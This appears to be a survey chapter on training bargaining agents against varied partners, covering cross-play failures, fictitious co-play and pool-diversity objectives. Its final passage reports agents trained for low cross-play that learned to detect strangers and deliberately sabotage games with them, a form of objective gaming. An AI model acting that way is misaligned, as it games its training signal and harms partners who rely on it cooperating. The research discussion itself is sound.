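# Training bargaining agents against varied partners so that they can agree with strangers

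## Why separately trained bargainers fail to agree

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates over how to divide something of value, such as a sum of money, a bundle of goods, or the gap between what a buyer would pay and what a seller would accept. Economists call this value the surplus, and it exists only if the two sides reach a deal. Both sides therefore gain from a deal, but each gains more from a larger share. Many researchers now build these agents by machine learning instead of writing their strategies by hand. The agent negotiates repeatedly, often against a copy of itself, and gradually adopts the behaviour that earned the highest reward. An agent trained this way usually reaches deals with its training partner but does much worse with an equally capable agent from a different training run.

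Most remedies change the partners that an agent meets in training. Fictitious co-play, for instance, trains one agent against a pool of others. Whether this variety helps depends on why separately trained agents fail to agree, and a game about dividing 10 units is enough to show why.

### Self-play and cross-play

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded high rewards. Its policy is its current rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on everything it has observed so far. In bargaining, the reward is usually the program's own share of the deal, so how much a policy earns depends on the partner. The best response to a partner, or to a mixture of partners, is the policy that earns its player the most against them. Two policies that are best responses to each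 other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

An agent needs a partner to train with, and in self-play that partner is a copy of itself or another agent that learns alongside it. Self-play became well known through chess and Go, which are zero-sum games of perfect information, where one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games. In other games, it can cycle and produce policies that an opponent easily exploits.

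Even when training converges, division games lack a second property of zero-sum games. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) points out that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, meaning that it secures the best result anyone can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A program that has learned one can therefore play a stranger without knowing which equilibrium the stranger learned. In a division game, a strategy from one equilibrium does well against its counterpart from the same equilibrium but may earn nothing against the counterpart from another.

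Cross-play can reveal this failure because it pairs agents from separate training runs, whereas self-play only pairs an agent with its own counterpart. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the strict form of the cross-play test, called zero-shot coordination. The parties may agree beforehand on a learning rule but not on random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events of a training run). They then train their agents without any contact, and the agents first meet in the test.

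### The Nash demand game

The simplest division game goes back to the mathematician John Nash. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* say that he used it in 1953 to support his earlier theory of which bargain two reasonable parties would strike. Two players simultaneously demand shares a and b of a fixed sum, here 10. If a + b is at most 10, each player receives their demand, and nobody gets anything left over. If a + b exceeds 10, both receive nothing.

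Every exact split of the 10 is an equilibrium, whether it is 5–5 or 9–1. If the second player demands 10 − a, the first player receives a by demanding a. Asking for more would push the sum over 10 and bring zero, and asking for less would bring less. The same reasoning holds for the second player. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) sets the game up as a learning problem in which demands are whole numbers from 1 to one less than the sum. With a sum of 10, that leaves exactly nine equilibria in which players do not randomise. No other pair of demands is an equilibrium. If the demands add up to less than 10, either player gains by asking for more, and if they add up to more than 10, either player gains by cutting its demand to what the other has left, which is always at least 1.

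All nine splits give the same total reward, so the total doesn't favour any of them in training, and the split a run settles on is mostly luck. Suppose that, early in a run, the random starting weights of the agent in the second seat lead it to demand 3 most of the time. The agent in the first seat then earns most by demanding 7. Once it does so regularly, the second agent earns nothing by demanding more than 3, so 3 becomes its best demand and the run settles on 7–3. Another run, with different starting weights, may settle on 5–5. People who play this game in a laboratory usually arrive at the equal split, but a freshly initialised network has no built-in tendency towards it.

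A convention is a stable way of dividing the surplus that one group of agents has settled on. It usually assigns shares by seat, so that the agent in the first seat gets 7 and the agent in the second gets 3. The seats can be buyer and seller, first and second mover, or labels with no other meaning. An agent that may be in either seat has to learn what to demand in each.

### Three agents and nine pairings

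Suppose three separate training runs produce agents A, B and C. Agent A has learned to split 10 between the first and second seats as (7, 3), agent B as (5, 5) and agent C as (3, 7). The table gives the joint payoff for each pairing.

| First seat | A in second seat (demands 3) | B in second seat (demands 5) | C in second seat (demands 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demands 7) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B (demands 5) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
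| C (demands 3) | 6 | 8 | 10 |

On the diagonal, each agent plays its own copy and the pair collects the full 10. The six cells off the diagonal are cross-play, and they pay 0, 0, 8, 0, 6 and 8, a mean of 3.67. Above the diagonal, both agents are in the seat where they are used to claiming at least half, so their demands total more than 10 and the deal fails. Below it, both demands are modest and some of the money goes unclaimed. Hu and colleagues also use the mean of the off-diagonal cells in a grid of pairings as the cross-play score in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

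The pattern holds for any two conventions. Let one give the first seat x and the other give it y, with x larger than y. When the x-agent sits first, the demands are x and 10 − y, which add up to 10 + (x − y). That is too much, and both get nothing. When the y-agent sits first, the demands are y and 10 − x, which add up to 10 − (x − y), and both players receive what they asked for. Averaged over the two seatings, the joint payoff is

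(10 − |x − y|) / 2, whenever x and y differ.

This gives 4 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 3 for A and C. The mean is again 3.67.

The formula is odd in that most of the loss comes from the first small difference between two agents' conventions. Agents with the same convention collect 10, but they collect 4.95 if their conventions differ by 0.1 and 3 if they differ by 4 units. An agent that has learned almost the right convention for its partner therefore does only slightly better than one whose convention is far off.

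A little slack would fix this. Suppose each agent demands s less than its convention allows in each seat. As long as the conventions differ by no more than 2s, both seatings end in a deal, and the average joint payoff is 10 − 2s. With s = 1, agents A and B would collect 8 together instead of 4, but each would also collect only 8 with its own copy. Self-play discourages slack because, if the partner always leaves 2 units unclaimed, the best response is to claim them. Training with a copy therefore tends to remove the slack an agent would need to agree with a stranger.

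A similar tension appears when an agent in the second seat must choose one demand without knowing whether its partner is A, B or C, each equally likely. A demand of 3 always succeeds and earns 3. A demand of 5 succeeds against B and C and earns 3.33 on average. A demand of 7 succeeds only against C and earns 2.33 on average. The agent's best response to this mixture is to demand 5, which fails in a third of the games. The pair then recovers 6 of the 10 units on average, whereas a demand of 3 would recover 8. So an agent can play the best average reply to its partners and still waste a good part of the surplus.

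The agent could do better only by finding out who its partner is, which it cannot do when both sides make a single, simultaneous demand. In the 2024 study of the demand game, players meet for a known number of rounds and see each other's last demand before making the next one, so such learning is at least possible.

In games with a shared reward, many agents do behave like A, B and C in practice. The grids of Hu and colleagues include agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that coordinated with their own training partners but failed with every other agent from the same training method. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* reports multiple incompatible conventions in each of its three test settings: a traffic game, a task combining navigation with communication, and a Stag Hunt, where players must take a risk to reach a joint goal. *A New Formalism,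 Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn at random to swerve left or right, then crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs.

Unlike the robots, which do equally well passing on either side, bargainers can earn more under one convention than another. In the first seat, agent A earns 7 under its own convention and 3 under C's, so it has a reason not to give way even if it recognises the clash.

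Separately trained agents do not always fail with one another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs did about as well with one another as with their own partners. A likely reason is that roads and lanes leave few equally good ways to behave, though the comparison does not test this. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (2024), Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues had language models from 2023 negotiate with their own copies and with one another. Most reached agreement more often with a different model. The copies had never practised reaching deals together, so they had no convention from joint training to lose when paired with a different model.

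How a language model plays against copies of itself can still be a poor guide to how it plays against other models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 12 ordered pairings in four simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, larger models that always cooperated with their own copies ended up in mutual defection with a smaller model that defected. In a game where the two players prefer different outings, the seat rather than the model determined which outing won. This looks like a convention about seats, but the favoured outing was also listed first, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

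### Deal or No Deal

The demand game is too simple to test an agent that is supposed to read its partner, so researchers often use a game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some are worth something to both. The players take turns negotiating how to divide all the items between them. If they agree, each scores the value of the items it receives. Otherwise, both score zero.

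In the original version, the players chat in English and then separately enter the division they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, they may also stop without a deal. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) replace the chat with alternating formal proposals, at most five from each player. They estimate that even in this version the first player can face some 13 trillion distinguishable situations. The game is still in use. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train current language models on it with free-form messages.

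Private values change what a convention looks like. In an invented example, two players divide one book, three hats and one ball. The first values a book at 3, a hat at 2 and a ball at 1; the second values them at 2, 1 and 5. If the first player takes the book and the hats and the second takes the ball, they score 9 and 5, for the largest possible total of 14. If the first player gives up one hat, the scores are 7 and 6. If the first gives up the book instead, they are 6 and 7. All three divisions are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other division improves one player's score without lowering the other's.

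An agent that learned in training to favor the largest total will hold out for the first division, while one that learned to favor near-equal scores will hold out for one of the others. The deal can fail even if neither agent is greedy. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) named this kind of clash normative disagreement and produced it in experiments in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Unlike in the demand game, offers arrive one at a time, so each refusal or counter-offer gives an agent some evidence about its partner's values and habits before the game ends.

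### Measures of success

It takes more than one number to describe how such a negotiation went, and studies differ in which numbers they report. The table below gives five common measures for the six cross-play pairings of A, B and C.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Games with a deal, divided by all games | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Joint value among agreed deals | Total payoff in games with a deal, divided by the largest total possible in those games | 22 of 30, or 73% |
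| Surplus recovered | Total payoff in all games, with failures at zero, divided by the largest total possible | 22 of 60, or 37% |
| Own payoff | One agent's average payoff, with failures at zero | A 1.5, B 2.5, C 1.5 |
| Nash product | Each player's average payoff minus what it gets without a deal, one multiplied by the other | 3.75 for A with B, 2.25 for A with C, 3.75 for B with C |

Wang and colleagues report joint value only for agreed deals, so estimating the surplus a pair recovered requires multiplying that value by the agreement rate. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.733 = 0.367. The product is exact when every game has the same amount at stake. In Deal or No Deal, the largest possible total varies between pools, so the product is too high if deals fail more often over pools with larger totals.

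The Nash product favours outcomes that are both large and even. Splits of 5–5, 7–3 and 9–1 all total 10, but their products are 25, 21 and 9. Ranking agents by Nash product can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their own payoff. In a study with human partners, Li and colleagues found that an agent from plain self-play earned 6.50 points per game for itself and left the humans 5.86. An agent they had selected for fairness earned 5.98 and left the humans 7.39. The fair agent had a lower payoff of its own but a higher Nash product, 44.23 to 38.12, and a higher total.

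Agreement rate is the easiest of these measures to inflate. An agent that always demands 1 will reach a deal every time with A, B and C, in either seat, and will earn 1. It also recovers a respectable-looking 60% of the surplus, because its partners get what they ask for.

Trained systems show the same thing in milder form. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model against a fixed partner. It reached a deal with that partner in 86.5% of games, but in those deals it took only 26.4% of the value it would have had from owning every item. It reached a deal with an unfamiliar partner, the larger model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in just 52.3% of games, but took 45.6% of that value when it did. The agreement rate multiplied by the share is nearly the same for both partners, about 0.23 with the familiar one and 0.24 with the unfamiliar one. The extra deals with the familiar partner therefore didn't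 increase the agent's overall return, although they did raise the surplus that the pair recovered.

Agreement rate is even less informative for recent models, because so many of them score near the top. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 language-model agents in price negotiations and found that the strongest closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much surplus they secured. The benchmark also includes cases where the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so any agreement is a mistake. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that reasoning models not specially trained to negotiate reached deals at least 91.2% of the time. The agent that had been trained reached deals about as often, so deal rate could hardly distinguish them. The study measures the surplus won separately.

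Averages over agreed deals err in the opposite direction because they leave out every failure. When Davidson and colleagues had each model split a single contested quantity with a copy of itself, the average payoff in agreed games was necessarily 0.50 for every model, but agreement rates ranged from 10% to 88%. When failures were counted as zero, average payoffs ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, an almost ninefold difference.

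In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, the most elaborate agent, which combined reinforcement learning with simulated look-ahead, averaged 8.0 points in its agreed deals with humans, against 6.2 for a model that only imitated human negotiators. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its dialogues, while the imitator did so in 76.5%. Over all dialogues, the elaborate agent therefore averaged slightly less than the imitator, 4.6 points against 4.7. Its human partners also did worse, averaging 4.2 points against 5.8 for the imitator's partners. The elaborate agent had done its reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitator, with which it reached a deal 94.4% of the time.

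## Fictitious co-play: a pool of independent agents and their checkpoints

The simplest way to vary an agent's partners is to repeat the training run with different random seeds, then train a new agent alongside the agents from those runs and their earlier checkpoints. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, named this method fictitious co-play (FCP) and showed that it works well in a cooking game where both players receive the same reward. The method doesn't require a shared reward, so it could train a bargaining agent too. But the earlier checkpoints, which helped most in the cooking game, also have the effect that is hardest to predict in a negotiation.

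### The two stages

The first stage builds the partner pool and the second trains an agent against it:

1. Start N agents from different random seeds and train each in self-play until its reward stops rising.
2. During each run, save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent as it stood at that moment. Keep a few from each run and freeze them, so that they never learn again.
3. Start a new agent. Before each game, draw one frozen copy at random as its partner, play the game, and update only the new agent.
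4. Repeat step 3 until the new agent's reward stops rising.

If P is the pool and J(σ, π) is the average reward that policy σ earns with partner π, the second stage looks for the σ that maximises

(1/|P|) × Σ J(σ, π), summed over every π in P.

That is a best response to an even mixture of the pool.

Because the N runs train separately, the pool can contain several conventions. The checkpoints add differences in skill, since an early checkpoint plays like a beginner and the last one like an expert. Saving them requires no extra training because each run passes through those stages anyway.

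Freezing the partners also matters because a partner that was still learning would adjust to the new agent, and the two could form another private convention. With frozen partners, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

Strouse and colleagues trained agents from 32 seeds, saved 100 checkpoints from each run, and kept three: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose reward came closest to half the final level. This gave a pool of 96 partners, a third of them untrained. The new agent's network included a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one step of the game to the next, and received the agent's own previous action and reward as inputs. The agent could therefore, in principle, work out during a game what sort of partner it had. But the training objective rewards only the average result, so good scores alone don't prove that it did.

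### Other sources of partners

The study compared FCP with three alternatives that used the same learning algorithm but got their training partners from different sources. Two of these were plain self-play and population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairings and all keep learning. In a shared-reward game, every agent gains by matching the others, so the population drifts towards one way of playing. Despite its similarity to FCP, population play can therefore produce partners little more varied than those in self-play.

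The remaining alternative, behavioural cloning play, trains a network to imitate recorded human games, then trains an agent with that imitator as its partner. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one imitator on half the data to serve as the training partner, and another on the other half to stand in for humans in tests. An earlier study had found behavioural cloning play the best available method for playing with new people, but someone must first collect the recordings.

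### Results in the cooking game

The game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive 20 points for every delivery. Some kitchens force the cooks to divide the work, and in a ring-shaped one they block each other unless both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

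The researchers first tested the agents with three groups of held-out partners: the human stand-in, 60 self-play agents with varied seeds, networks and amounts of training, and untrained agents. FCP did better than all three alternatives with every group. It even did better with the human stand-in than the behavioural cloning play agent did, although that agent had trained with a very similar imitator.

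Strouse and colleagues then changed the pool to test which parts of it mattered. One version left out the early checkpoints and kept only the 32 finished agents. Others gave some partners networks with no memory or much narrower layers. The table shows average deliveries per game.

| Test partner | Full FCP | Finished agents only | Full FCP, varied networks | Finished agents only, varied networks |
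|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stand-in | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the early checkpoints, deliveries with the human stand-in fell by more than half. Varying the networks recovered part of that loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were present. Two thirds of the 60 self-play agents were untrained or half-trained, much like the pool, which explains some of the benefit in the lower two rows but not the benefit with the human stand-in.

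The number of seeds mattered less than the checkpoints. With the stand-in, FCP made 8.4 deliveries using 4 seeds, 9.1 using 8, 10.2 using 16 and 10.6 using 32, and gained little from 64 or 128. In this game, adding partners at different stages of learning helped more than adding fully trained ones. FCP made 8.4 deliveries using 4 seeds with their checkpoints, compared with 4.7 using 32 seeds without them.

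The human test recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and earned 10 cents per delivery. Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soup overall. The study plots the average scores without listing them, but it reports t-statistics, which give the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty and are conventionally significant above about 2. The t-statistics for FCP's lead were 7.8 over behavioural cloning play, 8.2 over population play, 12.3 over self-play and 14.4 over the version without early checkpoints.

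Participants also preferred FCP to each alternative, though the preference over behavioural cloning play was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The agents' movements may explain this preference. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, and so did the FCP agent, which chose its most-used pot 55.5% of the time. The other agents mostly used one pot, whatever their partner was doing.

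### How later work changed the picture

These 2021 results now look less like evidence that FCP agents recognize their partners' conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failures between strangers in this kitchen happen simply because a stranger moves a little differently and leaves objects in unusual places, which puts the agent in situations it never saw in training.

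A toy game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice chose. But after self-play, Bob fails with a new Alice because he has only learned the bulbs that his own partner used. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scores perfectly with everyone, because the game has no convention to work out and he has seen all the bulbs.

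Gessler and colleagues then tested this in the kitchen by training agents only with their own copies, but starting games from situations that had arisen when different agents met. In the largest kitchen, the average score between strangers rose from 59 to 140, and in one that forces the players to cooperate it rose from 138 to 193. In the ring kitchen it rose from 96 to 198, but agents still scored 71 points more with their own partners. Walking direction is a real convention there, so broader experience probably solved only part of the problem.

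This would explain why the early checkpoints helped so much. These beginners wander, block corridors and leave onions or tomatoes on counters, so an agent that has played with them has seen most of the states a kitchen can be in. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) gets breadth by training agents in self-play across many different kitchens, without a partner pool, and reports that they coordinate with new partners, including people, in kitchens they have never seen.

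When conventions do matter, FCP has done much worse. Gessler and colleagues built harder kitchens in which, for instance, only one cook can see the recipe and the other must work out what to make. In two of them, the players can agree on signals only during the game, by noticing which deliveries succeed. A bargainer must do something similar with a stranger. FCP avoided the worst failures in these two kitchens but still coordinated poorly. Separately trained FCP agents averaged 6 and 23 points with one another, while self-play agents averaged −81 and −30 with strangers and 145 and 194 with their own partners.

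The comparison is somewhat unfair to FCP because the pool was small, as Gessler and colleagues acknowledge. It also paired FCP agents with each other, and neither had trained with a partner that adapts.

### What changes in a division game

In the one-shot demand game, broader experience cannot help. A player sees nothing before making its demand, so it never faces an unfamiliar situation, and the only difficulty is that its convention may clash with its partner's. A longer negotiation contains strange offers and unusual sequences of offers. Training with early checkpoints would make an agent familiar with these and would also teach it something about how much to ask for.

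An untrained partner might demand each whole number from 1 to 9 equally often. An agent that demands *a* then gets a deal with probability (10 − *a*)/9 and earns *a*(10 − *a*)/9 on average. The best demand is 5, which earns 2.78, though 4 and 6 are almost as good at 2.67. This partner therefore gives the agent a weak incentive to demand an equal split.

The lesson is different if the players take turns making proposals. Suppose the untrained partner accepts any proposal with probability one half, however bad it is, and the agent can make five. The agent does best by asking for 9 every time and refusing everything else. It gets a deal with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, and earns 8.7 on average, while proposing an equal split every time would earn only 4.8. The agent therefore learns to take nearly everything from a weak partner, whereas in the kitchen it learns to do more of the work itself,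 which benefits both players.

An agent with memory might confine that behaviour to weak partners, opening with 9 and backing down after a refusal. That does little harm if the game allows many rounds and the other side is patient, but with few rounds the agent could lose the deal. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned negotiators exploited opponents that conceded on a fixed timetable but learned to cooperate with some that responded to their behaviour, occasionally forcing a fairer result with threats that were not credible. However, Chang trained the negotiators against these types of opponent, so the result does not show what an agent would do with an unfamiliar one.

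Fictitious co-play's half-trained partner is the checkpoint that earns half the final reward, but this rule is ambiguous in bargaining. In the cooking game, half the reward means roughly half as much soup. If a bargainer's final share is 7, its half-trained checkpoint might demand 7 and fail to reach a deal half the time, or settle for 3.5 every time. Training with the first partner would teach the new agent to give way, while training with the second would teach it to push for more. Anyone building such a pool would therefore have to look at agreement rates and shares separately.

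Another problem is that runs with different seeds may not produce different conventions. If a network's initial weights strongly favour one demand, a run can move towards 7–3 by chance. But if both agents start out demanding almost at random, each has a reason to move towards 5, as calculated above. And if one network plays both seats without being told which it is in, its two copies make the same demand, and 5 is the most they can both demand and still agree. In either of these last two cases, all 32 runs could end at the equal split. The new agent would then learn to demand 5, as it would have in a single run, and would still get nothing from a stranger who insists on 7.

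*Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), which trained agents to negotiate contracts, gives some evidence that self-interested training need not end in equality. Two selfish agents that learned together ended with unequal scores, while two agents rewarded for caring about both sides converged to the same score. Unequal outcomes make a partner pool more varied only if different seats come out ahead in different runs. If the same seat always comes out ahead, every run supplies the same unequal convention. A cross-play table of the finished partners would show this with little compute. If the partners all agree with one another as well as they do with their own copies, more seeds of the same kind are unlikely to help.

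The new agent's goal also changes in a division game. With a shared reward, anything that raises its own score raises its partner's too, but here it is rewarded only for its own share. Its partners are frozen, so against one that always demands 7, the best it can do is ask for 3. The training that teaches an agent to follow a human cook's lead in the kitchen therefore teaches it to accept a firm opponent's terms in a negotiation, even as the beginners in the pool teach it to press soft ones. Its share would then depend heavily on how firm the other side appears. Two such agents might also do badly together, since each has trained only with partners that never respond to being pushed or accommodated in earlier games.

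### Population variety when interests conflict

The closest systematic evidence on partner variety when interests conflict comes from population play. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in several games, including a version of the cooking game. In HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game, six players collect apples for themselves. Apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, and a patch never recovers once the players strip it bare. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains in the short term by taking more.

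The study also measured each population's variety by its expected action variation, which is roughly the probability that two agents drawn from the population would act differently in the same situation. To test agents from one population, the researchers mixed them with agents from other populations and recorded the tested agents' rewards.

| Agents in population | HarvestPatch: variation | HarvestPatch: reward | Cooking game: variation | Cooking game: reward |
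|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 191.6 | 0.00 | 199.5 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 190.5 | 0.15 | 263.6 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 186.7 | 0.36 | 281.1 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 184.2 | 0.54 | 302.9 |

Increasing the population size raised diversity by about the same amount in the cooking game and HarvestPatch. Rewards rose by half in the cooking game, but in HarvestPatch they fell slightly, well within the noise. Larger populations produced stronger teams in Capture the Flag, a competitive game, but made no significant difference in a game about avoiding collisions in traffic.

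Variety may still help in other games where interests conflict. HarvestPatch has no deal that can fail, and picking the nearest apples may earn a high reward whatever the other five players do. If so, an agent gains little from knowing its neighbours, whereas in the demand game its best choice depends entirely on the other player. The test also used only five training runs per population size, and rewards varied a lot between runs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

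The measure of variety also has a weakness because, as McKee and colleagues point out, different actions can lead to the same outcome. Two negotiators might open with different items and still always finish at the same division. A pool of such agents would look varied but contain only one convention.

Another result from HarvestPatch is more worrying for a bargainer, because broad training seems to have benefited an agent's neighbours more than the agent itself. When the researchers varied the number of maps used in training, agents earned most if they had trained on few maps and joined a group trained on many, and least if the reverse was true. The experiment varied maps rather than partners, but a shared-reward game could not have revealed this difference.

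McKee and colleagues also gave four agents different preferences about how rewards should be distributed within the group. Variation was 0.37, compared with 0.30 among agents that shared the same preference or had none. Such differences are more directly relevant to bargaining than differences in the random seed, because an agent's preferences about how to divide rewards affect which offers it will accept.

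### The missing negotiation test

A brief literature search found no direct test of fictitious co-play (FCP) in a demand or negotiation game, though one may exist. The published FCP results discussed here all come from cooking games with a shared reward.

The closest experiment with people is in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, where 129 participants played 547 games of Deal or No Deal against five agents. Four came from a set of more than 100 trained with PSRO, a method that repeatedly adds new best responses to its pool, and the fifth came from self-play. None had trained against a frozen pool of independent self-play agents, as FCP agents do, so the experiment cannot show whether FCP would have done better than PSRO or self-play.

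*Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (2022) provides most of the materials for a proper test. It splits 36 programs from an international competition for automated negotiators into 20 training opponents and 16 held-out ones, and its bargaining problems into 56 for training and 28 for testing. A researcher could train one agent against the 20 programs and another against an FCP pool, then test both against the 16 held-out programs. Training the FCP agent with and without early checkpoints in its pool would also show whether unskilled partners are still useful for training when the agent can profit from their mistakes.

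## Objectives that make training partners differ

A pool of partners helps a bargaining agent only if the partners bargain differently, and training them with different random seeds doesn't guarantee that. Several methods add a diversity objective, a term in the training reward that increases when the members of a pool differ from one another. Researchers developed these methods for games with a shared reward, and some of the methods produce rather different pools in a division game than in those games.

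Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a small game that shows why changing the random seed can fail to produce different partners. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many sequences lead to one reward, and players using any of these sequences succeed together. Only one convention leads to the other reward, and it is incompatible with all the rest. The first self-play agent settled on one of the many compatible sequences, so agents trained from other seeds would probably have done the same.

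*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) reports a similar problem in a visually complex task for a robot and a partner, where earlier methods failed to generate diverse ways of coordinating. Its method addresses this by training a second network to recognise which partner variant is acting, and rewarding the variants for being recognisable.

### Rewarding different actions

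The simplest measure of difference compares what the members do. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced TrajeDi, which trains n pool members together with one extra agent that learns a best response to all of them. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises as

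J(BR) + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ)], summed over the n members.

Here BR is the extra agent, J of a single policy is its self-play reward, and α sets the importance of diversity. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the members' behaviour lies from the pool's average behaviour. For a single decision, as *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) writes it, the divergence is

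(1/n) × Σ πᵢ(a) × log(πᵢ(a) / π̄(a)), summed over members i and actions a,

where π̄(a) is the average probability of action a across the pool. TrajeDi extends this to sequences of actions, with a setting that moves the measure between single choices and whole games.

In Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, Lupu and colleagues started from agents that scored 24.24 with copies of themselves and 23.65 with strangers. A best response to a pool of such agents trained without the diversity term scored 23.66 with strangers, essentially no improvement. Adding the diversity term raised that score to 24.09, closing most of the gap between play with strangers and self-play.

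Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards actions that are rare in the pool. Each member receives

r − α × log π̄(a),

where r is the ordinary reward. If nine members of ten open by asking for 5 and one opens by asking for 7, the bonus is 0.11α for asking for 5 and 2.30α for asking for 7. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, print the bonus with a plus sign, but that would reward common actions and lower the entropy.

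The entropy of a pool's average policy equals the average entropy of its members' policies plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Ten identical agents that act at random therefore have a high-entropy average policy but zero divergence. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) deliberately includes the members' own entropy in its objective, partly to encourage exploration. The resulting pool varies in its actions but may contain few distinct conventions.

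Neither measure depends on what the actions achieve, a weakness they share with McKee and colleagues' measure of variety. Two members that always make different demands have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, whether they demand 5 and 6 or 1 and 9. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call differences between partners superficial when a single best response works equally well with both. An agent that trains with both partners learns nothing it wouldn't learn from one of them.

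### Rewarding incompatibility

Another group of methods uses the game's reward to tell conventions apart. If two agents do as well together as each does with a copy of itself, their differences don't matter. If they fail together, they probably follow different conventions.

LIPO, which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced, trains all members at the same time. Member A maximises

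J(A, A) − λ × max J(A, B), taken over every other member B.

The penalty therefore depends only on the member with which A is most compatible. In two small coordination games, LIPO found more of the possible solutions than the baselines, including ones with lower rewards. It also produced more robust agents in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. However, some members still shared a preference. Among the eight that Charakorn and colleagues show from one Overcooked run, two prefer tomato and carrot salad and two prefer chopped lettuce.

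BRDiv, from Rahman and colleagues, trains a separate best response for each of K members. Let C(j, k) be the reward when member j plays with the best response to member k. Training maximises

Σ C(i, i) + Σ [C(i, i) − C(i, j)] + Σ [C(i, i) − C(j, i)],

where the last two sums run over every pair of different members. This penalises total cross-play across the pool, whereas LIPO penalises only the highest value for each member. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also sums over all the other members when it uses BRDiv to build a pool of ten.

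Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in a game where two players must meet in one of four corners, a food-gathering game and a cooking game. In the first two games, agents trained with BRDiv partners generally did better with competent held-out partners than agents trained with TrajeDi partners or independently trained ones. The pool's BRDiv value also predicted the agent's reward, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. In the cooking game, BRDiv did worse than other methods with partners that could do only part of the task. BRDiv trains every member of the pool to play well with its best response, so the pool contains few unskilled partners. The 2026 benchmark keeps five checkpoints from each policy, which may help with this shortage.

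Both methods have a weakness, because a member can also fail with strangers on purpose. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) found that training for low cross-play produced agents that simply detected whether they were playing with their own partner. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a cook who puts a plate in a strange place. The cook's own partner picks it up, and the two work normally. If nobody picks it up, the cook sabotages the game. Two such members may cook exactly alike and still score nothing together.

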